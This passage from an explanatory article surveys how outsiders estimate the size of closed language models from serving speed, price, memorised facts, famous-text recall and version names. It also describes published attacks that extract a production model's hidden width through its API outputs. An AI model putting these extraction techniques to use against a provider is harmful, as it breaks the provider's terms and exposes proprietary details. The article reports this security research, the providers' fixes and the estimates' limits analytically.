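| 8-bit storage | 330 billion |
| 4-bit storage | 660 billion |
| Two servers instead of one | 330 billion |
| Blackwell chips, at 8 terabytes per second | 400 billion |
| Two tokens produced per reading of the parameters | 330 billion |
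| 5.2 milliseconds per token lost to delays between chips | 114 billion |
| Blackwell chips, 8-bit storage and two tokens per reading | 1.6 trillion |

The same observed speed is therefore compatible with limits from 114 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, and no assumption in the table is unusual.

A server running a dense model reads all of the model's parameters at each step. A busy server running a mixture-of-experts model reads most of the experts at each step, so the number of parameters read is usually closer to the total count than to the active count.

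Serving many requests together, called batching, is what makes these models affordable. The server reads the parameters once and uses them for every request in the batch. For a dense model, this costs almost no speed until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens at a batch size of

b* = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For an H100 with 16-bit parameters, b* is about 300. It is therefore hard to tell from one user's speed how many others share the server, although the cost per token depends heavily on that number.

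### Why speed falls with the square root of size

If bandwidth were the only limit, a developer could make any model faster by spreading it over more chips. But the chips have to combine their partial results about four times per layer, and the delays grow as more chips take part. Beyond some number of chips, adding more makes the model slower. *Inference economics of language models* works out the best possible time per token for a large dense model at this point:

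minimum time per token ∝ layers^(2/3) × parameters^(1/3)

In typical dense models, the number of layers grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters, so the first factor contributes parameters^(1/6). Together the factors give parameters^(1/2), so speed is inversely proportional to the square root of size, and a model four times as large runs at half the speed.

The rule fits the available data well. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. If Llama 3 8B runs at 400 tokens per second, the rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one, close to the speeds of the fastest providers using Nvidia chips. Groq's chips also suggest that bandwidth isn't the main limit. Each has up to 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, over twenty times as much as an H100, but they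 run the same models only two to three times as fast.

Turned around, the rule gives an estimate of size:

parameters ≈ 8 billion × (400 ÷ tokens per second)²

For the model that generates 60 tokens per second, this gives about 360 billion parameters, more than twice the first estimate. Squaring also magnifies errors, so if a developer doubles a model's speed without shrinking it, the size estimate falls to a quarter of what it was.

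Speed-based estimates can be far off, as with Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a release summary, reports that Anthropic serves it at 52.8 tokens per second and sells a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times that speed. For the same model, the rule gives about 460 billion parameters at the standard speed and 73 billion in fast mode.

### GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Patel and Wong argued that GPT-4 was too fast to be a dense model and also pointed to its low price of $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. They put the practical limit for a server with eight H100s at about 300 billion feed-forward parameters.

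The limit depends on the size of the server, though. According to leaked details, GPT-4 ran on clusters of 128 A100s. At about 1.55 terabytes per second each, these could read a trillion 16-bit parameters nearly 100 times a second, before delays and other losses. The price doesn't show whether the model was dense or sparse either. At $1 per chip-hour and 5% of the A100's rated speed, a dense trillion-parameter model would cost around $36 per million tokens to run, and OpenAI charged $60. A sparse design is likely because it would have been much cheaper to run, but OpenAI could have served a dense one.

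In December 2024, Epoch AI applied the same kind of reasoning to newer models. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Epoch AI took the leaked design of GPT-4, scaled it down in steps, and calculated the speed and cost of running each version on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per hour. A model about an eighth of GPT-4's size matched GPT-4o best, suggesting roughly 200 billion total parameters. Epoch AI warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

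Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive, at about 60 tokens per second and $15 per million output tokens. Epoch AI guessed that it had around 400 billion parameters, partly because it hardly slowed down on prompts of 100,000 tokens.

The later paper provides a check on both figures because it includes a model with GPT-4's leaked design. On H100s, with a small model helping to draft the text, that model's top speed is 106 tokens per second, even when cost is ignored. GPT-4o ran at about that speed or faster and was cheap, so it was very probably smaller than GPT-4. The evidence that Sonnet was smaller is weaker. By the paper's figures, a model of GPT-4's size could run at 61 tokens per second for $4.53 per million tokens, with H100s at $2 per hour. Anthropic could have sold a model that large at Sonnet's speed and price and kept 70% of the revenue. The 400 billion figure therefore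 depends mostly on a guess about Anthropic's profit margin.

Both estimates also depend on GPT-4's leaked size, which could be wrong. If GPT-4 was half that size, an eighth of it would be about 110 billion parameters.

Other calculations have since used the GPT-4o figure. In *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), Epoch AI widened the range to 100 to 400 billion parameters and used the top of it to avoid understating energy use. It assumed that a quarter of the parameters, or 100 billion, were active, and estimated that a typical answer needed about 0.3 watt-hours. If GPT-4o were an eighth the size of GPT-4, with the same supposed sparsity, it would have only 35 billion active parameters, and the same arithmetic would give 0.1 watt-hours.

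### What a price says about size

A price can be turned into a size if the profit margin is known:

active parameters ≈ price per token × (1 − margin) × FLOP per dollar × utilisation ÷ 2

It is hard to observe how fully companies use the chips that serve their customers. Epoch AI estimated this utilisation from the prices of open-weight models, since many companies compete to host them and probably earn little on each token. Generating a million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would cost about 22 cents on H100s running at full speed, but hosts charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, utilisation was about 6%.

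At the same utilisation, GPT-4o's $10 price would cover the cost of running a model with 1.16 trillion active parameters at no margin, 580 billion at a 50% margin, and 230 billion at an 80% margin. OpenAI's margin on GPT-4o isn't public, so the price alone sets only a very high ceiling on the model's active parameter count.

Price changes are equally ambiguous evidence of model size. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 when it released the model in November 2025, compared with $75 for the previous Opus (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). Some analysts took the cut as a sign of a smaller model, and others thought Anthropic had moved a model of similar size to better hardware. A lower profit margin would also explain the cut.

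Competition also affects prices. Willison (2026) noted that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and that their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both cost $8 and $40. It is much more likely that the two companies were responding to each other's prices than that they had built equally large models and then shrunk them both by 20%. OpenAI also cut its price for cached input, text that the system has already processed, by 60%, so even the prices of a single model can change by different percentages.

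Opus 5's fast mode costs $50 per million output tokens, twice the standard price. A size estimate based on price would therefore be larger for fast mode than for standard mode, but one based on speed would be smaller.

### Which way the errors go

The table lists features of a model or its serving setup that an analyst might overlook, and how each would distort an estimate of total size.

| Overlooked feature | Estimate from speed | Estimate from price |
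|---|---|---|
| Very large batches | too high | too low |
| Lower-precision storage | too low | too low |
| Speculative decoding | too low | too low |
| Newer chips than assumed | too low | too low |
| Sparsity | too low | too low |
| Delays between chips | too high | too high |
| Long prompts | too high | too high |
| A high profit margin | no effect | too high |

Speculative decoding affects speed more than any other factor measured in *Inference economics of language models*. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. If each token has an 80% chance of acceptance and the small model drafts five at a time, the large model advances by about 3.4 tokens per pass. The paper finds that this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost, after allowing for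 drafting time. The gain depends on how often the two models agree, so a model's measured speed can change with the kind of text it generates.

Halving the precision of the stored parameters cuts the time per token by about 20%, and each new generation of Nvidia chips adds about 25% to the speed at a given cost. Together with speculative decoding, these improvements make a model about three times faster. An analyst who did not account for any of them and applied the square-root rule would underestimate the model's size almost tenfold.

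Long prompts have the opposite effect, because the server has to store data about every earlier token and reread it for each new one. For Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, the server reads an extra 36 gigabytes per generated token for each request with 100,000 tokens of context. For a batch of seven such requests, the extra reading comes to 252 gigabytes, more than the 244 gigabytes of the model itself.

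These errors partly cancel when an analyst compares two models that one developer serves at the same time, because the models are more likely to run on the same hardware and software. Analysts can therefore infer that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4 Turbo more safely than they can estimate either model's parameter count, though OpenAI may have run GPT-4o on better chips.

### Response times in 2026

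Later speed measurements have revealed more about design than about size. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude 5 models take to begin answering prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It fitted

time to first token = α + βx + γx²

where x is the length of the prompt. In standard attention, the work grows with the square of the length, so γ is positive.

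GPT-5.6's response times clearly curved upward as prompts got longer. For the version called Terra, another 10,000 tokens added 0.07 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds to one of a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, they added 0.13 seconds at either length, so Anthropic seems to have replaced or reduced standard attention in that model. Claude Opus 5's response times were too noisy to rule out a curve as steep as Terra's. Epoch AI suspects that queueing and routing cause much of the noise.

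The part of the response time that grows linearly with prompt length depends on the number of active parameters and on how many chips share the work. For Sonnet 5, it is about 12.9 seconds per million prompt tokens. That would mean 26 billion active parameters on eight H100s running at half their rated speed, or about 207 billion on 64. Anthropic doesn't say how many chips it uses for a request, or which kind.

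### Why output probabilities reveal a model's width

Probabilities give more direct evidence about a model's internals. At its final step, a language model converts a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The number d is the model's width, or hidden dimension. In symbols,

z = Wh

where h is the hidden vector, z is the list of scores, and W is a fixed table with d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

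Whatever the prompt, z is a weighted sum of the same d columns. If a researcher collects the scores for many prompts side by side in a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where H contains the hidden vectors, and so

rank(Q) ≤ d

The rank of the output matrix is the largest number of columns of which none can be made by combining the others. In a model with a width of 2, for example, two different outputs would normally be enough to reconstruct all the rest. In a real model of width d, new outputs stop adding information once there are d of them, which reveals the width. Rounding errors blur this point slightly, but it still appears as a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each further dimension contributes.

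APIs return probabilities instead of raw scores, but the width can still be estimated from them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the same limit applies to probabilities, because taking their logarithms and subtracting the average logarithm recovers the scores up to a constant. They estimated the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, spending less than $1,000 on API fees.

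In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used API outputs to find the widths (hidden dimensions) of two older OpenAI models, 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They checked the method on six open models and came within one of the true width for five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. They also recovered gpt-3.5-turbo's width, and OpenAI helped them confirm that the method worked.

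A model's parameter count depends on its depth and design as well as its width. An ordinary dense Transformer has about 12d² parameters per layer, where d is the width, which gives 174 billion for GPT-3's 96 layers. With a width of 4,096, each layer would have about 200 million parameters. A dense model with 175 billion parameters, the size that some lists give for ChatGPT, would then need around 870 layers, an implausible number. The rival figure of 20 billion would need about 100. Meta's dense LLaMA 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture of experts with 47 billion parameters in total, both have this width. The measurement is therefore strong evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo was no longer a dense model of GPT-3's size, but it isn't enough to determine the parameter count.

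*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) adds that some designs pass information through a narrower layer near the end. The measured dimension can then overstate how much independent information the hidden vector carries.

Both 2024 methods needed an API that let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder or more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues had argued for keeping this access, because customers could use the outputs as a signature to check which model they were getting and whether the provider had changed it.

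### NightVision

Most commercial providers now return a probability only for the token that the model chose. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed how to estimate a model's width from these single probabilities. Their method, NightVision, then uses response times to estimate depth and parameter count. They tested it on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters.

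The estimated width was off by 23% on average, and by 9% for mixtures of experts. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models above 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and parameter count were within about 53% of the true values on average, but Ellis and colleagues calculated this figure using each model's true width. When they used the estimated width instead, as anyone studying a closed model would have to, the average errors in a test on larger models were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

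The method was much less accurate for some dense models, with errors in width of 49% to 64%. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the largest test collected too few outputs to span all 4,096 dimensions, so the method could give only a lower bound on width. This is a serious problem for frontier models, which are probably much wider. No model in the test was wider than 4,096, a third of GPT-3's width.

Collecting more outputs is expensive. Ellis and colleagues needed 100 billion to a trillion tokens per model, with a median of about 400 billion, which would cost $2 million at $5 per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues' 2024 method was 12 to 190 times cheaper, but it depends on API features that providers have since removed.

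The parameter count also depends on proportions that outsiders can't observe, such as the width of the feed-forward networks. For the open models, Ellis and colleagues looked these up where they could and otherwise used Llama 3 8B's proportions. For a closed mixture-of-experts model, the number of experts would also be unknown, and experts can hold nearly all of the parameters. Ellis and colleagues say they haven't tested the timing estimates on mixture-of-experts deployments or across different serving systems.

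The depth estimate may fail completely for some current models, because it assumes that response time grows with the square of prompt length. In the tests, the Qwen 3.5 models didn't fit the line that worked for the others, and Epoch AI says they use standard attention in only a quarter of their layers. Claude Sonnet 5 shows almost no quadratic growth, so there would be hardly anything for this method to measure.

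## Estimating size from memorised facts and texts

Outsiders can also estimate a closed model's size by testing how much it has memorised. A model can work out 17 × 24 from general rules, but it can give the year a small museum was founded only if it stored that year in its parameters during training or guesses correctly. If each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information, a model that recalls more facts needs more parameters. Unlike price and speed, recall doesn't depend on the developer's chips or profit margin.

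### How much a parameter can hold

The argument starts from a simple inequality:

N ≥ F / c

N is the number of parameters, F is the number of bits of information in the facts the model can recall, and c is the number of bits one parameter can store.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured c by training models from scratch solely on fictional biographies, up to 20 million of them. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits, and the next four attributes add about 31 bits. The place of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, so remembering one person's attributes took about 23 parameters.

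"Enough" meant seeing each fact about 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, the models stored only 1 bit per parameter. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training tokens, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Putting a marker such as a website's domain name in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of 2.

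*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) got a higher figure with random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Its small GPT-style models stored about 3.5 bits per parameter in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.8 in 32-bit. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and found about 0.8. The number of bits stored per parameter therefore depends heavily on what a model has to memorise and how researchers measure it.

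The inequality is also useless on its own because a test of practical length covers too few facts. It takes about 9 bits to pick out a founding year from 500 plausible ones. Answering 1,400 such questions correctly would therefore show that a model stores about 12,600 bits, which requires only 6,300 parameters at 2 bits per parameter. The questions have to represent a far larger body of facts that nobody can list, so researchers give the same test to open models of known size and compare the results.

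### Seven tiers of obscure questions

Bojie Li, of the startup Pine AI, published the best-known test of this kind in April 2026. Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes are 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The first tier includes the capital of Norway, the fifth the founding year of Eliot, Maine, and the seventh the country where Tadekho Hill is. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. For the hard ones, Li used the database Wikidata and publication records, because a language model can't write reliable questions about facts it hasn't memorised. 345 of the questions ask for a particular computer scientist's field, plus one piece of evidence such as a paper or a co-author.

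Six "landmark" models determined the tiers. Five are open models with between 0.5 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in tier 4, for example, if a model with 235 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 32 billion didn't. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six missed. Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be sized fairly because its own correct answers defined tier 6. The first version of the paper estimated it at 40.8 trillion parameters, but the current version leaves it out of the main estimates.

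A model's accuracy, A, is the average of its seven tier scores. In the current version, from July 2026, Li fitted a straight line to 93 open models from 19 developers:

A = 0.159 log₁₀(N) + 0.242

where N is total parameters in billions. Turned around, this gives an estimate of size:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to a size estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. A model ten times as large scores about 16 percentage points higher, so each extra point of accuracy raises the size estimate by about 16%.

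The line explains 91% of the variation in accuracy among the 93 models (R² = 0.910). Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line, and estimated the omitted model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 above and below the estimate, so its upper end is about ten times its lower end.

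For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation and active parameters 41%. Part of this gap is statistical, because the active counts lie close together and leave less variation to explain. But the gap also fits experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which a model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters at a time and its capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3.

The interval of 3.2 is probably too narrow for a closed model. Before fitting the line, Li removed models that refused to answer unusually often or that later training had damaged. Nobody can tell in advance whether a closed model belongs in that group. Several open models, including some that may have stayed in the fit, are far off the line:

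| Model | True size | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 405B | 405 billion | 22 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |

The last two rows are for the same parameters in two modes, but their estimates differ twelvefold. DeepSeek V4 Flash shows that an estimate from recall can be far too high as well as too low, so it isn't a strict lower bound.

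The size estimates for the strongest closed models are also extrapolations. No open model scored above 77.3%, and the two largest in the fit have about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters. GPT-5.5 got at least 96% in each of the first four tiers, so it differs from its rivals almost entirely in the last three, where 43% of the questions are about computer scientists. A developer that trained on more academic web pages would therefore appear to have built a larger model.

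### How the scoring moved GPT-5.5

The first version of the paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly on social media. Two outside researchers then reran the published code and found two serious problems.

One problem was in the scoring. The original test took off a point for each wrong answer and gave nothing for a refusal. Suppose a small model gets 10 of a tier's 200 questions right and 150 wrong, and declines the other 40. Its tier score should be (10 − 150)/200 = −0.7. The code raised every negative tier score to zero, although Li had written that it didn't. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess a lot. Accuracy then appeared to rise more slowly with size, so a high score led to a higher estimate of the number of parameters.

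The other problem was in the questions, 131 of which the two researchers flagged as ambiguous or wrong. About two thirds of these were about a computer scientist who shared a name with another researcher. With the floor and the flagged questions removed, their estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They warned readers not to take 1.5 trillion as the real size either. They were showing that defensible choices could change the estimate more than sixfold.

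Li accepted the criticism and published results for a dozen combinations of settings, with estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He said that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He also said that AI agents had largely produced the work in about four days, and that he had released it before anyone had reviewed it.

The July revision drops the penalty. A wrong answer now scores the same as a refusal, so no tier score can be negative and the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 questions after a new audit. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The earlier reply gave 7.6 trillion for the same no-penalty setting. Removing the 89 questions changed individual estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop must have another cause.

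The revised paper shows what the same answers would imply under other scoring rules:

| Points for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores raised to zero | R² | 90% interval, either way | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no effect | 0.910 | factor of 3.2 | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.25 | yes | 0.936 | factor of 2.6 | 4.1 trillion |
| −0.25 | no | 0.931 | factor of 2.7 | 3.0 trillion |
| −1 | yes | 0.934 | factor of 2.7 | 4.9 trillion |
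| −1 | no | 0.830 | factor of 5.4 | 1.5 trillion |
| −2 | no | 0.723 | factor of 9.9 | 0.97 trillion |

Li chose the first row because it leaves nothing to tune, which is a reasonable principle for a measuring instrument, but three of the other rows fit the open models more closely. Those three give estimates from 3.0 to 4.9 trillion. The rows that give much lower figures fit much worse, so 1.5 trillion now looks less likely than it did in the spring. The data can't show which of the better-fitting rules is right for a closed model, and the stated interval for each row doesn't include the uncertainty about which row to use.

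### No gain over time at a fixed size

One of the paper's results came through the dispute intact. Models have become much more capable for their size, and the "densing law", a published claim about this trend, puts the doubling time of capability per parameter at about 3.5 months. Li tested whether the law applies to factual recall, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The regression was

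A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

where β₂ is the change in accuracy per month for a model of fixed size. If recall per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, β₂ would be

0.149 × log₁₀(2) / 3.5 ≈ 0.0129

or about 1.3 percentage points a month. The fitted value was 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. That is indistinguishable from zero and far below the prediction. The two outside researchers, working with the first version's data, tried to break the result by controlling for developer and model family, removing the landmark models, and scoring with and without the floor. The trend stayed close to zero each time.

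By contrast, at a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 2 points a month among the 30 open models with published results. Scores rose by about 0.6 points a month on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 0.03 on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, though only ten models had SimpleQA scores. Model size explained 52% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores and 90% of the variation in Li's accuracy for the same models.

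This result doesn't refute the densing law, which was about capability in general. It suggests that developers have found better ways to train reasoning without finding ways to store more facts per parameter. That gives size estimates based on factual recall an advantage over benchmark imputation, where a curve fitted to older models goes out of date within months.

The advantage has limits. At the top of the 95% interval, recall would improve by about 4 points a year, and a line fitted to models a year older would overestimate a new model's size by a factor of nearly 1.9. The line could instead underestimate new models' size if developers filled more of the training mix with generated reasoning problems and less with obscure web pages, because the models would then recall fewer facts.

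### Refusals and the shrinking Claude Opus

Taken literally, the probes show Anthropic's largest regular models shrinking after Opus 4.6. Without reasoning, the estimates are about 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. The drop from 4.6 to 4.8 is more than fivefold, well outside the factor of 3.2.

The answers themselves suggest another explanation. This is how the four models did on tier 5:

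| Model | Correct | Wrong | Remainder, mostly refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 9% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41% | 4% | 55% |

Opus 4.8 gave far fewer correct answers than Opus 4.6, but also fewer wrong ones, because it mostly declined to answer. When these models did answer, every version was right about 90% of the time. With no penalty for errors, a refusal scores the same as a mistake, so a model that Anthropic has trained to be more cautious gets a lower score and a smaller size estimate.

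Even a small penalty for wrong answers narrows the gap. With the floor, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 761 billion at −0.25 points per wrong answer, and to 1.5 trillion at −2. The estimate for GPT-4.1 falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion at −2, because the model almost never refuses. On the hardest tiers, 98% to 99% of its failures were confident wrong answers.

None of this proves that Opus 4.8 still holds the facts it declines to state. A smaller model that reliably declined questions it couldn't answer would produce the same table. Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds, which is a fair way to account for refusals, but the estimates can't show whether Anthropic increased the model's size, reduced it or left it unchanged.

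The wording of the questions may add to the problem. Li's questions about computer scientists end by inviting the model to say if it doesn't know the person, and a cautious model will do so more often than one that tends to guess.

### Next-word accuracy on famous texts

A second method tests models on texts that nearly all of them have seen, rather than on obscure facts. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses 37 such texts, including *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. Nikolić gave each model between 4 and 24 consecutive words from a text and had it predict the next one. Larger models predicted the correct word more often.

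For each text, Nikolić sampled 100 positions at each of six passage lengths and asked the model for each word with five differently phrased prompts. A word counted as correct if any of the five prompts produced it. Four obscure recent works served as a baseline for how well a model predicts text it has not memorised. This takes 123,000 prompts per model. The result is a profile of 444 numbers: the accuracy for each text and length, and the same accuracy minus the baseline.

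Principal component analysis then reduces the profile to a single score, z. It finds the weighted combination of the 444 numbers along which the models differ most. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that this combination reflects size, so Nikolić checked it against 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The fit was

N ≈ 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

in billions, with an R² of 0.95. When each model was left out in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the truth. Half the estimated size therefore serves as a cautious lower bound.

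A separate test compares models in pairs, averaging the difference in their accuracy within each of 37 texts. A model trained more often on one text will do better on it at every passage length, so counting those results separately would exaggerate the evidence. If one model were no better than the other, positive and negative differences would be equally likely, so the test flips the signs of the 37 differences at random many times and checks whether the real total is unusually high. When the test found that one model was better, it was correct about nine times in ten. The second lower bound is the size of the largest dense model that the target beats on this test, and Nikolić reports the higher of the two bounds.

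The method assumes that all developers trained on these famous texts to a similar extent. In support, Nikolić found that the 37 texts rank similarly across models by how easy they are to continue, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure works. This is weaker support than it looks, because two models could rank the texts identically even if one had been trained on all of them three times as often. A ranking of only four obscure works is also bound to be erratic.

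### How tight the lower bounds are

Nikolić tried the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models and reported that every bound was valid. The bounds ranged from 11% of the true size, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, to 86%, for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B.

The second of those figures seems to be a mistake. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22 billion. But Microsoft built it on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion because the experts share the rest of the network. Li's table gives the correct figure. The lower bound for the model is 151 billion, which is about 7% too high. The other 15 of the 16 bounds are valid and range from 11% to 60% of the true size. One narrow miss doesn't discredit the method, but it shows that the bounds are empirical and not guaranteed.

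The bounds are loose because the calibration used only dense models. In this test, a mixture of experts usually performs like a much smaller dense model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total, but its results match those of a dense model with 118 billion. The ratio between the two sizes varies so much across models that Nikolić found no multiplier for turning a bound into an estimate.

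The supply of large dense models also limits the pairwise test. The three largest models in the reference set have 111, 124 and 405 billion parameters, so the test can't give a value between 124 and 405 billion, or above 405 billion. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a lower bound of 111 billion, which is the size of Cohere's Command A, the largest reference model that each of them beat. Nikolić reads the shared bound as a sign that OpenAI had stopped enlarging its models. The gaps in the reference set are a simpler explanation, since three models of quite different sizes could all share that bound.

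### The two methods on the same models

The table compares the two methods. Nikolić tested models with reasoning turned off, so where Li's estimates differ between modes, the table uses the ones with reasoning off. For models outside Li's main list, the estimates come from putting the published accuracy into the formula.

| Model | Estimate (Li) | 90% interval | Lower bound (Nikolić) |
|---|---|---|---|
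| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion–6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion–3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 390 billion | 122 billion–1.2 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 500 billion | 156 billion–1.6 trillion | 12 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3 trillion | 390 billion–4.0 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 240 billion–2.5 trillion | 405 billion |
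| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 9–88 billion | 49 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 15–157 billion | 405 billion |

The two figures for GPT-4.1 differ twentyfold but don't contradict each other, because 2.2 trillion is a central estimate of total parameters and 111 billion is a deliberately low lower bound.

A lower bound of 111 billion would be unusually loose, though, at 5% of 2.2 trillion. The loosest bound among the open mixtures of experts was 11% of the model's size. If GPT-4.1 behaved like those models, it would have about 1 trillion parameters at most, which is inside the interval from the probes but near its lower end. GPT-4.1 mini is harder to reconcile, since its bound of 12 billion is only 8% of even the lowest size in its interval. Either OpenAI's models are unusually bad at continuing famous texts or they recall unusually many obscure facts for their size. Training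 them not to reproduce books could cause the first, and a good choice of training text could cause the second.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the probes corresponds to 245 billion parameters, with an interval that starts at 77 billion. Even 77 billion is implausibly large for a dense model with its measured width of 4,096, so the probes overestimate its size unless it was a mixture of experts. The lower bound of 9 billion from famous texts is plausible for a dense model of that width. For GPT-4o, analysts used price and speed to estimate about 200 billion parameters, which lies inside the probes' interval and above the lower bound from famous texts.

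The two estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 contradict each other, since one is below 157 billion parameters and the other is above 405 billion. Refusals are probably the cause, because Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of Nikolić's prompts tells the model to give its best guess if it is unsure, so caution should matter much less there. Results for Hermes 3 405B support this explanation. Its estimated size from the probes was only 22 billion parameters, and it gave hardly any wrong answers on the hard tiers, so it must have refused most of those questions. The estimate from famous texts was within a factor of two of its true size.

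The two methods can give opposite results about whether model size rose or fell. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Haiku 4.5, the estimate from the probes falls from 78 to 28 billion parameters, while the lower bound from famous texts rises from 35 to 49 billion. The famous texts are better evidence when a model often refuses to answer. If it answers freely, the probes give a more informative range, because the lower bound gives little indication of how much larger the model might be.

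### Checking the probes against Grok and GPT-4

Developers rarely disclose the sizes of leading closed models, but Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are based on a 3-trillion-parameter model, which allows one direct check. The probes give 2.1 trillion for Grok 3, with an interval from 642 billion to 6.6 trillion, and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, with an interval from 619 billion to 6.3 trillion. Both estimates are about a third too low, an error typical of the open models. They agree closely, as they should if the models are the same size. This is the best evidence so far that the method works on closed models above 1 trillion parameters. However, it covers only one size, and finding the true value within a tenfold interval is a weak test.

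The estimate for GPT-4 matches the leaked size less closely. The model's accuracy of 68.6% corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, roughly a third of the leaked 1.8 trillion. The interval extends to 2.0 trillion, so it only just includes the leaked figure.

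## What version numbers and tier names say about scale

The easiest clue to a closed model's scale is its name. For several years, each whole-number step in OpenAI's version numbers seemed to mean about 100 times more training compute, and each half step about 10 times more. Some forecasters still rely on this pattern, although GPT-5 probably broke it in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra falls far short of it.

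### A hundredfold for each whole number

If a whole step multiplies compute by 100, a half step multiplies it by √100, or 10, and a step of one tenth by about 1.6. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the rule is

training compute ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 × 100^(version − 4) FLOP

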